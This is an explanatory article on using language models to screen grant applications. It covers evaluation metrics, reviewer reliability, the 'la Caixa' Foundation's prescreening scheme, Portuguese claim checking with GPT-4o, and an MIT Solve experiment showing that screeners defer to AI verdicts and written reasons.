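# Using language models to screen grant applications: triage, impact scoring and how to check them against funders' judgement

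## How applications are screened and how a screening tool is judged

Grant screening is how a funder sorts applications before deciding which to fund. Research councils, charitable foundations and government agencies all do it, because they receive more applications than they can fund and often more than their experts can read with care. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, but some funders now use large language models for part of it. These are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can read a document and answer questions about it in ordinary prose. A screening tool is any automated system used in this work. Sorting applications into those to reject, read closely or pass on is called triage, as in hospitals.

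The usual way to test a screening tool is to compare its decisions with those of human reviewers. The comparison needs some care because grant reviewers disagree with one another a good deal.

### From submission to award

Funders first check whether an application is eligible. Staff at Ireland's Health Research Board compare every new application with the published rules on who may lead a project, who may join the team and what the research may cover (HRB, 2026). Many such rules require little judgement. *Common causes of application rejection*, from the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), lists uninvited resubmissions, expired permission to use a research facility, and applications above a university's quota. When a university exceeds its quota, NERC rejects the most recently received applications first.

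The relevance screen is next. The funder decides whether an application fits what it wants to fund, regardless of the application's quality. British funders use the terms "remit" or "scope". According to Innovate UK's *General guidance*, which covers the UK's grants for business innovation, a single official decides after reading only the applicant's answer to the scope question, and lets borderline applications through.

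The funder rejects an application without full review (a desk rejection) if it fails at this point or looks hopeless at first glance. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the UK's research councils, may soon do more of this. Its list of changes to grant assessment includes a test of an initial triage of applications.

The remaining applications go to experts. The UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) typically seeks three reviews of each proposal, according to its *Peer review process*. *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) describes the council's process from 2013 to 2018 in more detail. Reviewers graded each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding), and the council usually rejected those that averaged below 4.5. The others went to a panel of 15 to 20 academics and a few users of research, along with the applicant's two-page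 reply to the reviewers. Two panel members scored each proposal on a ten-point scale, and the panel discussed and ranked the leading ones. The panel chairs and a council official then decided which proposals to fund within the budget. Of the proposals that received reviewer scores, 21% were funded.

Some schemes add a short outline stage before this process. In an interdisciplinary scheme described by UKRI (2023), three reviewers score each outline, the chairs re-examine outlines whose scores diverge, and at most 300 applicants then write a full proposal.

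If an application is wrongly passed on, the next stage can still reject it, but a wrongful rejection usually can't be corrected. HRB does not accept disagreement with reviewers as grounds for an appeal, and Research Ireland's *Appeals of Funding Decisions Policy* (2025) admits only factual inaccuracy and procedural error. Innovate UK allows no challenge to its scope decisions, and UKRI's *How we make decisions* states that funding decisions are final. An appeal can therefore correct a mistake in how an application was handled, but not a reviewer's misjudgement of the idea. Applicants often can't resubmit the same proposal either. The ESRC, for example, considers resubmissions only by invitation.

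Review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) normally discuss about half of their applications, but they now discuss about a third to cope with a backlog. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, panels mark the middle third "competitive but not discussed". NIH still considers those applications for funding, and only the bottom third is eliminated at this stage.

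### The jobs a language model can take on

At the eligibility stage, a language model can check fixed rules, but it is useful only when the answer is in free text, because ordinary software checks form fields just as well. A model can also judge an application's relevance, and it can score quality as an expert reviewer does. It can produce an impact score, a number meant to express how much good a project would do if funded, which requires a guess about the world outside the application. It can also write reasons for staff or the rejected applicant. Even if those reasons are fluent, they may not be what produced the score, and they may encourage deference, the tendency of human reviewers to follow a tool's recommendation whether or not it is right.

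Most funders have so far used AI only for the more modest tasks in this range. In *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook based on two years' work with 13 research funders, Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) found funders using AI to match reviewers to proposals, spot similar proposals, check eligibility and check the quality of reviewers' reports. They suggest that the limit of legitimate use might still be the old division of labour, in which staff handle administration and fellow researchers judge content. The relevance screen is hard to place in that division, because staff usually do it but have to read for content. They also point to European privacy law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing, with safeguards that include human intervention and an explanation.

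In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), for example, put the assessment criteria that UKRI publishes for applicants and reviewers into a written instruction (the prompt), added the text of a proposal and asked a model for a score. They never showed the model how earlier applications had fared. A language model picks its words by probability, so the same proposal may get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. The researchers therefore put each proposal to their main model ten times, with small changes of wording, and averaged the results. Four 4s and a 5 average 4.2, which suggests that the proposal is slightly better than one that gets a 4 every time.

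Developers can instead train a model on past applications and their outcomes, adjusting it until its predictions fit those outcomes. Nobody specifies the criteria, so the model learns whatever separated winners from losers, which may include the applicant's gender or university as well as the quality of the idea. Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that such a model will probably handle radically new ideas or unusual combinations of disciplines badly, because few past applications resemble them. A prompted model doesn't need to be trained on the funder's past decisions, and the funder can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. But it still has any biases from its general training, which are harder to inspect than a list of criteria.

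### Recall, precision and rank correlation

Suppose a funder receives 100 applications. Its reviewers would keep 20 for the next stage if they read them all. A screening tool keeps 30 of the same 100. The reviewers' verdicts are the reference decisions, the human judgements with which the tool's output is compared. Running the tool on an old call, where these decisions already exist, is called a backtest.

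| | Tool keeps | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers would keep | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Reviewers would reject | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 4 applications that the reviewers would keep but the tool rejected are false negatives. The 14 that the tool kept but the reviewers would reject are false positives. Recall is the share of the reviewers' picks that the tool also keeps, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of the tool's picks that the reviewers would also keep, here 16 out of 30, or 53%. Both figures are well above the 30% recall and 20% precision that picking 30 applications at random would give on average.

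Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match, is 82% here, but a tool that rejected every application would score 80%.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all applications that end up funded or that deserve to be. In the example, the base rate is 20%, assuming the reviewers' 20 are the deserving ones. If only 5 in 100 applications deserved support in a more competitive call, an equally good tool would still catch 80% of them and wrongly pass the same proportion of the rest as before. It would keep 4 good applications and about 17 others, so its precision would drop from 53% to 19%. Precision is therefore a poor way to compare tools used by funders with different base rates.

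Where a tool gives scores instead of verdicts, the usual measure is rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 saying how far two scorers put the same applications in the same order. The common version, Spearman's rho, comes from the gap *d* between the two ranks of each application:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

If reviewers rank five applications 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the tool ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and Spearman's rho is 0.8. Rho is -1 if the tool completely reverses the reviewers' order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Thelwall and colleagues use rank correlation because all their models gave higher average scores than human reviewers, and the models' scores were usually much closer together. A pass mark based on the human scores would have meant something quite different for the models, even where they ranked sensibly.

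Rank correlation does not show which part of the ranking a tool gets right. A tool that reliably identifies the weakest applications but orders the rest at random can have the same rank correlation as one that does the reverse. Only the first is useful for early rejection, so a funder also needs to know the tool's recall at the cut-off it plans to use.

### Why an early false negative usually costs more

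Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, argue that an early screen should be judged on recall first, ahead of precision or accuracy. Later reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that gets through, although it takes up some of their time, whereas a good proposal that the screen removes is never reconsidered and its author gets no real assessment.

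A little arithmetic shows how far this goes. Let *p* be the chance that reviewers would want an application, *M* the cost of missing one they would want, and *R* the cost of a needless review. Passing the application on is the better bet whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × R, that is, whenever p > R / (M + R).

If missing a good application is twenty times as bad as a wasted review, the funder should send to review any application with more than about a 5% chance of being good. Innovate UK's practice of letting borderline applications through follows the same reasoning, without an explicit calculation.

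The ratio varies between funders. A funder that screens out a good application funds another in its place, so it loses only the difference in value between the two. When fifty nearly equal proposals compete for ten grants, that difference is small, even if the rejection hurts the applicant badly. A funder looking for one outstanding project among hundreds of ordinary ones could lose far more. The argument also depends on reviewers being able to handle the extra reading. If they skim because there are more applications, false positives in screening will cause them to miss good applications.

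### How far reviewers agree with one another

All of these measures treat the reviewers' verdict as the right answer. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) calls that assumption into question. The researchers reproduced the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Pier explained in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers did this differently.

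Pier and colleagues' result is striking, but others have read too much into it. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, pointed out that NIH had funded all 25 of those applications. Reliability, the statistic at issue, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers reading the same one. If all the applications are good, they differ little in quality, which lowers reliability. Across 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues estimated reliability at 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the better-scored two thirds, the single-reviewer estimate fell to zero. Pier and colleagues had shown that reviewers struggle to choose among good applications, but not how well they tell good applications from bad ones.

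Agreement between reviewers is still low in British data that are not limited to winning proposals. Jerrim and de Vries analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 ESRC proposals and found a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers of the same proposal. If opinions follow a bell curve, two reviewers would put a random pair of proposals in the same order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers whom the applicants had nominated gave the top grade 59% of the time, compared with 17% for independent reviewers.

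These disagreements affect who gets money. Among proposals with two strong independent reviews and one other review, 54% were funded when the third review was a strong one from a nominated reviewer, and 27% when it was a weak one from an independent reviewer. Jerrim and de Vries chose this comparison because nominated reviewers are nearly always positive, so real differences in quality explain less of the gap than they would in a simple comparison of good and bad scores.

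*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) suggests that funders would gain very little by correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers. In 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement; most of it seemed to depend on the particular pairing of reviewer and application. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, a funder would need at least eight reviewers per application, which few could afford.

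Reviewers' judgements are somewhat more reliable for triage. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because a much wider range of scores counted as unfundable. Still, the result fits Erosheva and colleagues' finding that human judgements of which applications are weak are a more reliable reference than human rankings of the strong ones.

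Noise in reviewers' scores also limits how closely any tool can match them. In standard measurement theory, even a tool that perfectly measured what reviewers are trying to assess would correlate with their scores at no more than the square root of those scores' reliability. Jerrim and de Vries put the reliability of a single ESRC review at about 0.17, so the maximum correlation is roughly 0.4 with one reviewer and 0.6 with the average of three. A correlation of 0.3 with a single reviewer could therefore be close to the best achievable. Some of the "false negatives" in a backtest will also be applications that a different set of reviewers would have rejected.

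More reviewers would raise that ceiling, but agreement would still not be a test of merit, because a whole panel can share a mistake. Evidence on whether reviewers pick the projects that turn out best is mixed. In *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Li and Agha studied NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 and found that, among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang et al. (2016) found that output varied widely at any given score, though the very best-scored applications earned more citations. Later results are also an imperfect measure of an application's merit. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a sound idea for a vaccine that researchers have to abandon because of unexpected side effects.

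A screening tool can match reviewers' judgements well but be bad at picking the best projects, or the reverse. A funder that only wants to reduce its staff's reading can judge a tool by its agreement with reviewers, which it can measure from its own records. If it wants to choose better than its reviewers do, it needs to know what the projects achieved, and for rejected applications there is usually no project to assess.

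## The "la Caixa" Foundation: early rejection with two human checks

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, runs the longest-documented screening scheme of this kind. It uses language models in its yearly health research call, which gives biomedical researchers in Spain and Portugal up to €500,000 per project, or up to €1 million if several institutions apply together. Each call attracts 500 to 700 proposals and funds about one in twenty. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8, and the best 80 or so go on to interviews, where panels choose the winners.

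The foundation wanted to remove some immature proposals before review because reviewers had complained about how many they had to assess. According to Newman-Griffis and colleagues, the models were meant only to find proposals that experts would probably score low, not to grade proposals or pick winners. The foundation pays its reviewers, but it cared more about reducing their workload than about saving money.

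### How the models flag a proposal

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes three models that work independently. They are BioLinkBERT-Base, BioELECTRA-Base and a second copy of BioLinkBERT-Base with an "adapter", a small set of extra layers that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. All three are much smaller and older in design than the models behind today's chatbots. Each one takes in a text and gives the probability that it belongs in each of a few categories. The models don't write anything, although Science|Business called the system generative AI.

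The developers trained the models on the full text of proposals from earlier calls and the reviewers' scores, leaving out personal data and the sections on the team's background. The training data included both winning and losing proposals, sorted into three classes by score. For the 2023 call, the bottom class covered scores below 5.54, the middle class 5.54 to 6.19, and the top class scores above 6.19. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. The foundation retrains the models every year, and the class boundaries move slightly each time.

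Reviewers' scores are noisy and the middle class is only 0.65 points wide, so a different set of reviewers could easily have moved a proposal across a boundary. Reviewers also score the team, which is not included in the models' input. The leader and team account for a quarter of the score under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025.

Two former members of the call's selection committees then read every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting a proposal, it goes to full review with the rest. A rejection therefore needs three models and two people to agree. By contrast, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI cut half the applications to a UK cybersecurity call before any person read them.

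### The hidden trial of 2022

In 2022 the foundation ran the models alongside its normal procedure without acting on the results. All 546 eligible proposals went to peer review, so the foundation could later check what happened to the ones the models would have removed. This is a better test than a backtest because nobody knew the outcomes when the models made their predictions.

All three models put the same 116 proposals in the bottom class, and another 100 were put there by only one or two. The foundation gave all 216 to the human readers, along with 13 that no model had flagged. The readers, who knew that the pile was mixed, restored 30 of the 116. The new procedure would have rejected the other 86, one of which won a grant.

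The call funds between 25 and 33 projects a year, according to Newman-Griffis and colleagues. If the foundation had rejected 86 proposals at random, it would have lost four or five winners on average, and at most one in only 2% to 7% of draws. The foundation's result is therefore encouraging but not conclusive. The interview stage is a stronger test because more proposals reach it. About 17 of 116 randomly chosen proposals would have reached an interview, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that only one of the flagged proposals did, the same one that won the grant. The models clearly could recognise proposals that reviewers would score badly.

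The human readers did less well. None of the 30 proposals they restored reached the interviews, and they confirmed the rejection of the one flagged proposal that went on to win. Rejecting all 116 flagged proposals without a human check would have lost the same single winner. The readers also dismissed one of the 13 unflagged proposals, which won a grant too. Two mistakes are too few to measure how good the readers were, but the trial gives no evidence that their check saved a project worth funding.

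These results come from people who work for the foundation, for the company that built the system with it, or for SIRIS, a consultancy that the foundation hired to review the process, but their paper reports the mistakes as well as the successes.

### Three rounds in numbers

The foundation began rejecting proposals this way in 2023. The 2025 figures come from a Nature news report, which Briefly summarises in *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The totals for proposals and awards match those in the foundation's *34 biomedical research projects with potential social impact receive 26 million* (2025).

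| | 2022 (trial only) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by the models | 116 (21%) | 98 (20%) | 122 (17%) |
| Restored by readers (share of flagged) | 30 (26%) | 35 (36%) | 46 (38%) |
| Rejected before review (share of all) | 86 (16%) | 63 (13%) | 76 (11%) |
| Sent to full review | 460 | 430 | 638 |

The readers overturned a larger share of the flags in 2025 than in the trial, so they were not just approving whatever the models proposed. The foundation encourages them to restore proposals because it considers losing a good project much worse than doing an unnecessary review. But the figures don't show whether the readers have become more independent or the flags less convincing.

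Of the 638 proposals that went to full review in 2025, 34 won grants, a success rate of 5.3%. If the foundation had sent all 714 to review and funded the same number, the rate would have been 4.8%. The screen therefore made little difference to the mix of proposals reviewers saw.

The screening did save some work. Three or four experts review each proposal, so rejecting 76 of them avoided between 228 and 304 reviews, or 11% of the total. But two people also had to check each of the 122 flagged proposals, which added 244 readings. The total number of readings therefore hardly fell, and the saving depends on how much quicker a check is than a full review. If a check takes a quarter of the time, and each full review would have involved three experts, the net saving was about 167 reviews, or 8% of the reviewing. The financial saving is also small. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues put the cost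 of the whole selection process at about 3% of the programme's funding, which would be roughly €780,000 of the €26 million awarded in 2025. Even if all of that went on peer review, 8% of it would be only about €62,000.

At a workshop after the trial, many of the readers questioned whether the screen was worth the foundation's resources and suggested a lottery among the proposals that passed it. The foundation replied that even a small reduction in immature proposals helps reviewers, and that larger programmes could gain more from the method. It rejected the lottery because about 30% of proposals were immature but still reached peer review. By that estimate, the screen misses more weak proposals than it catches.

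The foundation could probably catch more of them by relaxing the rule that all three models must agree. In 2023, only one of the proposals flagged by just one or two models reached the interviews, and it didn't win a grant. But each additional flag would require two more human checks and add to the risk of rejecting an unusual project by mistake.

### What became of the flagged proposals

Bouzón-Arnáiz, speaking for the foundation in the report that Briefly summarises, said, "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected." The 2022 trial supports the weaker claim that these proposals had a low chance. One in 86 of the proposals marked for rejection won a grant, compared with about one in 20 overall.

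Since the trial, nobody has found out how the rejected proposals would have fared. The 76 rejected in 2025 have no peer-review scores, and a few might have won funding. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe the system as evaluating itself, because each rejection counts as a "win" once two experts have confirmed the models' judgement. This is a poor measure of accuracy, because the experts know that the models have marked the proposal for rejection, and some of their agreement may be deference. The proposal that the readers wrongly dismissed in 2022 would also have counted as a win.

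The readers themselves had said that knowing about the flag might keep them from approaching a proposal neutrally, and they discussed not being told. The foundation refused because readers who didn't know would have to assess each proposal in full, so the check would no longer save any work. The check is quick because the readers start by assuming the proposal is weak, but that assumption also makes their agreement less informative.

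Restored proposals give better evidence because they go through full review. Of the 65 proposals restored in the trial (30) and in 2023 (35), one from 2023 reached the interviews and none won a grant. About ten of 65 ordinary proposals would have reached the interviews. The models' negative assessments were therefore mostly right, even where a reader had doubted them. The published figures for 2025 don't show whether any of the 34 grants went to one of the 46 restored proposals.

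### Learning from past winners

The main objection to a system like this is that it repeats the funder's past preferences. The foundation itself told its readers that the models may flag a proposal for being too innovative. Such a proposal may then be rejected without getting a score that could correct the models.

Investors face a similar problem. In Saïd Business School's *Algorithms Are Deciding Which Startups Get Seen By Venture Capitalists or Not*, the Oxford professor Thomas Hellmann warns that models trained on past investments may favour founders who resemble those already backed. One venture capital firm's system screens about 1,000 start-ups a week and leaves a few dozen for people to look at. The "la Caixa" system is much less selective. A proposal passes unless all three models classify it as similar to past failures, so it doesn't need to resemble past winners, and the majority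 of unusual proposals may well get through.

Still, the trial's mistakes fit the objection. Both of the winning proposals that the readers dismissed were very different from what normally succeeds in the call. The models had also flagged one of the two, which had divided the peer reviewers because some thought its impact would be too local. Peer reviewers have conventional tastes too, but here the panel had a chance to overrule them. The call's rules encourage "unconventional approaches to health problems", which the models are most likely to misjudge.

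The foundation relies on its human readers to rescue such work. That makes sense in principle, since an experienced scientist can see merit in an idea that resembles nothing in the training data. But in the trial, the readers failed to do so in both cases with a known outcome. Clearer instructions may have helped since then, but the foundation has not published a later test to show it.

Requiring three models to agree protects applicants against mistakes that only one model makes. This is only a partial safeguard, because two of the three start from the same base model and all of them were trained on the same proposals and scores, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Yearly retraining could make this worse. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the bottom class to include proposals that the screen has already rejected, as well as those that reviewers scored low. If the readers wrongly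 confirm the rejection of an unusual proposal, it can become an example of a bad one in the next year's training data.

The same process could pass on prejudice against groups of applicants. Before the trial, the foundation examined its past evaluations for bias, including by gender and geography, and found no systematic evidence. Leaving out personal data also helps, although an applicant's first language may still show in the text. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues recommend checking whether the models flag a disproportionate share of proposals led by women, but report no results from such a check.

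The foundation has only partly answered the objection, reported by Science|Business, that language models neither understand proposals nor can explain their decisions. The developers run the models again on each section of a proposal separately, and then on the whole text with one section missing. If the models rate a proposal higher without its section on ethical and social issues, that section was lowering its score. This identifies the section to check, but not whether it describes a poor plan or a good plan in unusual words. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call explainability the system's major limitation, and the foundation has since approved a project to study it.

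An applicant who doesn't know why they were rejected will struggle to challenge the decision. Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, makes this point in ERR News' *Prorector* about the Estonian Research Council's planned test of AI. She asks how anyone could meaningfully contest a funding decision influenced by an AI assessment whose reasoning is hard to follow.

### The rising cost of a wrong rejection

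The "la Caixa" Foundation's 2025 rules explain the screen and refer applicants to the published paper, and applicants can opt out, according to Newman-Griffis and colleagues. But the rules allow no appeal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had wanted applicants to be able to contest a rejection. They called the lack of an appeal their major point of concern, because the readers check applications only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the models.

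The foundation has instead increased the penalty for rejection. In 2025, applicants whose proposals failed the screen could lead a new one the following year, but those whose proposals passed it and then scored below 5.50 in peer review could not. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) barred both groups from leading a proposal in the next call. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026) keeps the ban and raises the peer-review threshold for future bans to 6.00.

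The ban treats the two groups alike, even though three or four experts have fully reviewed a low-scoring proposal, while one that fails the screen has had only two quick readings. The ban also covers the lead researcher at each partner institution, so mistakenly rejecting a proposal from a consortium of five institutions can keep five people from leading a proposal the following year. The more harm a mistake can do, the more reason the foundation has to send doubtful proposals to full review.

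## Checking rules and drawing up shortlists in Portugal, at MIT Solve and at Stanford

In the "la Caixa" scheme, the models pick out weak proposals and people check the rejections. Funders in Portugal and the United States have instead tried using models to give human screeners extracted facts, recommendations or whole reports to use in their own decisions. How well this works depends partly on whether people can check the model's output. A reviewer can compare an invoice with a form in a few seconds, but has no quick way to check a verdict that an idea isn't good enough.

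### Energy claims in Portugal

Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe two systems they built for Portuguese government programmes. Both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that can read images as well as text.

The larger programme reimburses householders for improvements such as new windows, insulation and solar panels. It had a budget of €30 million and received about 80,000 claims, with an average of eleven documents each. For every claim, reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items, few of which needed much judgement. They checked, for example, whether the invoice was in the applicant's name and whether it listed the same solar panels as the technical documents.

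The system first converts the applicant's form into separate fields. GPT-4o then extracts the corresponding details from the attached documents, and the system compares the two. If the names match, it marks that item "No Verification Needed". If the form and the invoice give different amounts, say €1,254 and €1,323, it marks the item "Manual Check". It never approves or refuses a claim. About 10% of the documents were in formats the system couldn't handle, and it flagged those for reviewers to check by hand.

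The system processed all 80,000 claims in less than three weeks, at a cost of about 9 cents each, or roughly €7,200 in total. In a test on 200 claims containing about 7,000 fields, 88% of its outputs were correct. Most of the errors were false alarms or mistakes that a reviewer would spot at once.

Marques and colleagues estimate that reviewers could skip the manual check for 76% of fields. This figure is a little high, because it includes obviously wrong outputs, such as those with a misplaced digit, which a reviewer can only spot by looking. The worst error is missing a real discrepancy, because the reviewer would then skip that field. The test found very few of these errors. But 80,000 claims with 35 fields each make 2.8 million fields, so missing a discrepancy in even one field in a thousand would leave about 2,800 unnoticed.

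Reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1%, which means each claim took about 17% less time. The whole evaluation finished more than two months sooner. The productivity gain is useful but much smaller than the 76% might suggest. If reviewers skipped every check they could, and all the checks took equally long, checking fields made up only about 22% of their work (0.17 / 0.76). Otherwise, they must have kept checking many fields that the system had cleared.

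Reviewers who had helped develop the tool liked it, as did many experienced reviewers who started using it later, with estimated time savings of up to 40%. Others struggled to use it or lost confidence after seeing it make mistakes, though usually minor ones. A funder gains little from a tool that its reviewers don't trust enough to use, although the better-known danger is that reviewers defer to it too much.

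After the system was introduced, the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, and requests to applicants for clarification fell slightly, from 2.13 to 2.05 per claim. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were making fewer mistakes. They may be right, but the system was introduced partway through the evaluation, when reviewers already had more practice, and the later claims may have been simpler.

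### Business plans in Portugal

The second programme offers €32 million to small and medium-sized companies that want to expand abroad. Applications average more than 50 pages, and reviewers said that summarising them was the slowest part of the job. GPT-4o gets the same guidelines as the reviewers and, for each of its six tasks, only the relevant sections of the application. The tasks include drafting the summary, checking for inconsistencies between documents, and suggesting scores with reasons for some sections. It has no access to past applications or government databases, so reviewers keep the tasks that depend on them.

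Judging a company's proposed activities leaves more room for disagreement than matching an invoice to a form. Marques and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 764 past applications that people had reviewed without AI, asking it to decide which proposed activities were valid and whether each was a marketing or an organisational activity. GPT-4o agreed with the reviewers on the type of activity about 70% of the time, and agreed more often with the applicants' own labels.

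GPT-4o's agreement with individual reviewers on whether activities were eligible ranged from 58% to 85%. Seven of the eight reviewers had acceptance rates of 93% or more. If those rates refer to the same activities, a tool that approved everything would have agreed with each of the eight reviewers more often than GPT-4o did.

Marques and colleagues also report a large improvement in alignment between the model's summaries and the reviewers', but this result is weaker than it looks. They used cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.77 for 50 applications from earlier calls and 0.99 for 11 applications from the latest call, in which reviewers had the tool and could see the model's drafts. Measures of shared wording also rose, from below 0.35 to above 0.9, which suggests that reviewers kept the drafts almost word for word. Similarity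 scores can't show whether the drafts were very good or the reviewers had stopped forming their own view of what mattered in an application.

### The screener at MIT Solve

MIT Solve is a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs yearly competitions for technology with a social purpose. Winners receive $10,000, a nine-month support programme and access to further funding. More than 2,200 teams applied in 2024, and the first screening usually removes about half the applicants. Two screeners judge each application independently and confer only if they disagree.

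They ask five questions, in this order:

1. Is the application complete, appropriate and intelligible?
2. Does the project have at least a prototype?
3. Does it address the competition's question?
4. Does it rely on technology?
5. Is it good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time?

An application fails if the answer to any of the questions is no. Solve's staff regard the second, third and fourth questions as objective, and the first and last as subjective. The third is effectively a relevance screen, and answering it takes more interpretation than "objective" suggests.

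*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from Harvard Business School and the University of Washington built an AI screener with Solve. They wrote a separate prompt for each question and included examples of applications that had passed or failed it the year before. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2023, then reasoned through the application in writing and gave a short explanation of its verdict and a percentage probability that the application met the criterion.

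An application needed at least 75% on every question to pass. The researchers chose this threshold because Solve wanted to remove more than half of the applications, and they admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 writes its percentages as text after writing its reasoning, so they are not strictly probabilities.

### The experiment

The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 applications to Solve's 2024 health competition. GPT-4 passed 20 of them and failed 28. The researchers then recruited 228 people to screen the same applications. Of these people, 72 had some expertise, including 20 Solve staff and 52 judges or others connected with the organisation. The other 156 were business undergraduates in Washington or students and recent graduates from a leadership programme for people from low-income families.

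The study compared three conditions. In the first, called "human-only", screeners worked without a recommendation. In the second, they saw GPT-4's pass or fail verdict on each question, and in the third they saw the verdicts with written reasons. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, in random order, and judged 5 to 15 applications in each. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for every application. About 21 people judged each application in each condition. All screeners could open an AI-written summary of the application, so even the "human-only" condition involved some AI.

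The table gives the share of human decisions that matched GPT-4's verdict. The middle two rows come from the pass rates that Lane and colleagues report.

| GPT-4's verdict | Screeners saw no verdict | Saw verdict only | Saw verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective question | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective question | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |

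The first column shows how often GPT-4 agreed with screeners who hadn't seen its verdicts. They agreed 54% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. The screeners passed 68% of applications and GPT-4 passed 42%, and random choices at those rates would agree about 47% of the time.

Nearly all of this small advantage came from the objective questions. Screeners without a recommendation passed 78% of the applications that GPT-4 passed and 76% of those it failed on subjective grounds. GPT-4's judgement that an application wasn't good enough or wasn't intelligible therefore barely predicted what an unaided screener would think of it.

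Screeners followed these verdicts anyway. A verdict alone raised agreement on subjective failures by 20 percentage points, and a verdict with written reasons raised it by 32. Because screeners were shown the verdicts at random, the verdicts must have caused most of this change. On objective failures, the reasons made no detectable difference. That makes sense if screeners can check for themselves whether a project has a prototype. A claim that a project is too vague or too weak is harder to check, so a fluent argument has more influence.

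Lane and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts in how far GPT-4's recommendations to fail an application swayed them. Wagh and Hanna are more reassuring in *The Future of Grant-Making*, MIT Solve's own summary of the early findings, where they report that experienced reviewers used the AI selectively, to supplement their own judgement. Both accounts may be true, since people can feel that they are using advice selectively even when it sways them as much as it sways others.

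Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When GPT-4 failed an application on objective grounds and gave reasons, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. The researchers see the extra clicking as a sign of closer scrutiny. But they didn't assign anyone to click more, and people who already disagreed with a verdict may have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to reject it.

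### Do written reasons improve decisions?

Following GPT-4's verdicts more closely would be good if they were better than the screeners' own. To test whether they were, the researchers needed a reference decision from outside the experiment. Their conclusions have changed somewhat between versions of the work.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, which used the ratings of outside judges, screeners who saw only the AI's verdict chose better applications than those who worked without AI or those who also saw its reasons. A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screeners in both AI conditions did better than people alone, with no extra benefit from seeing the reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in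 the newest version, verdicts alone improved decisions but verdicts with reasons did not. That version compared decisions with those of a panel of four experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*.

So it is still unclear whether a verdict with reasons is better than no AI at all. Written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI's verdict, but they didn't lead to better decisions than the verdict alone in any of the three versions.

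The newest version also reports that reading the reasons made screeners especially likely to accept a recommendation to reject, and that false negatives, judged against the expert panel, rose substantially. Okoone, a consultancy, adds that the reasons also led screeners to pass fewer weak applications. That might be a good trade in fraud detection, but it is a bad one in a first screening, where false negatives usually do more harm.

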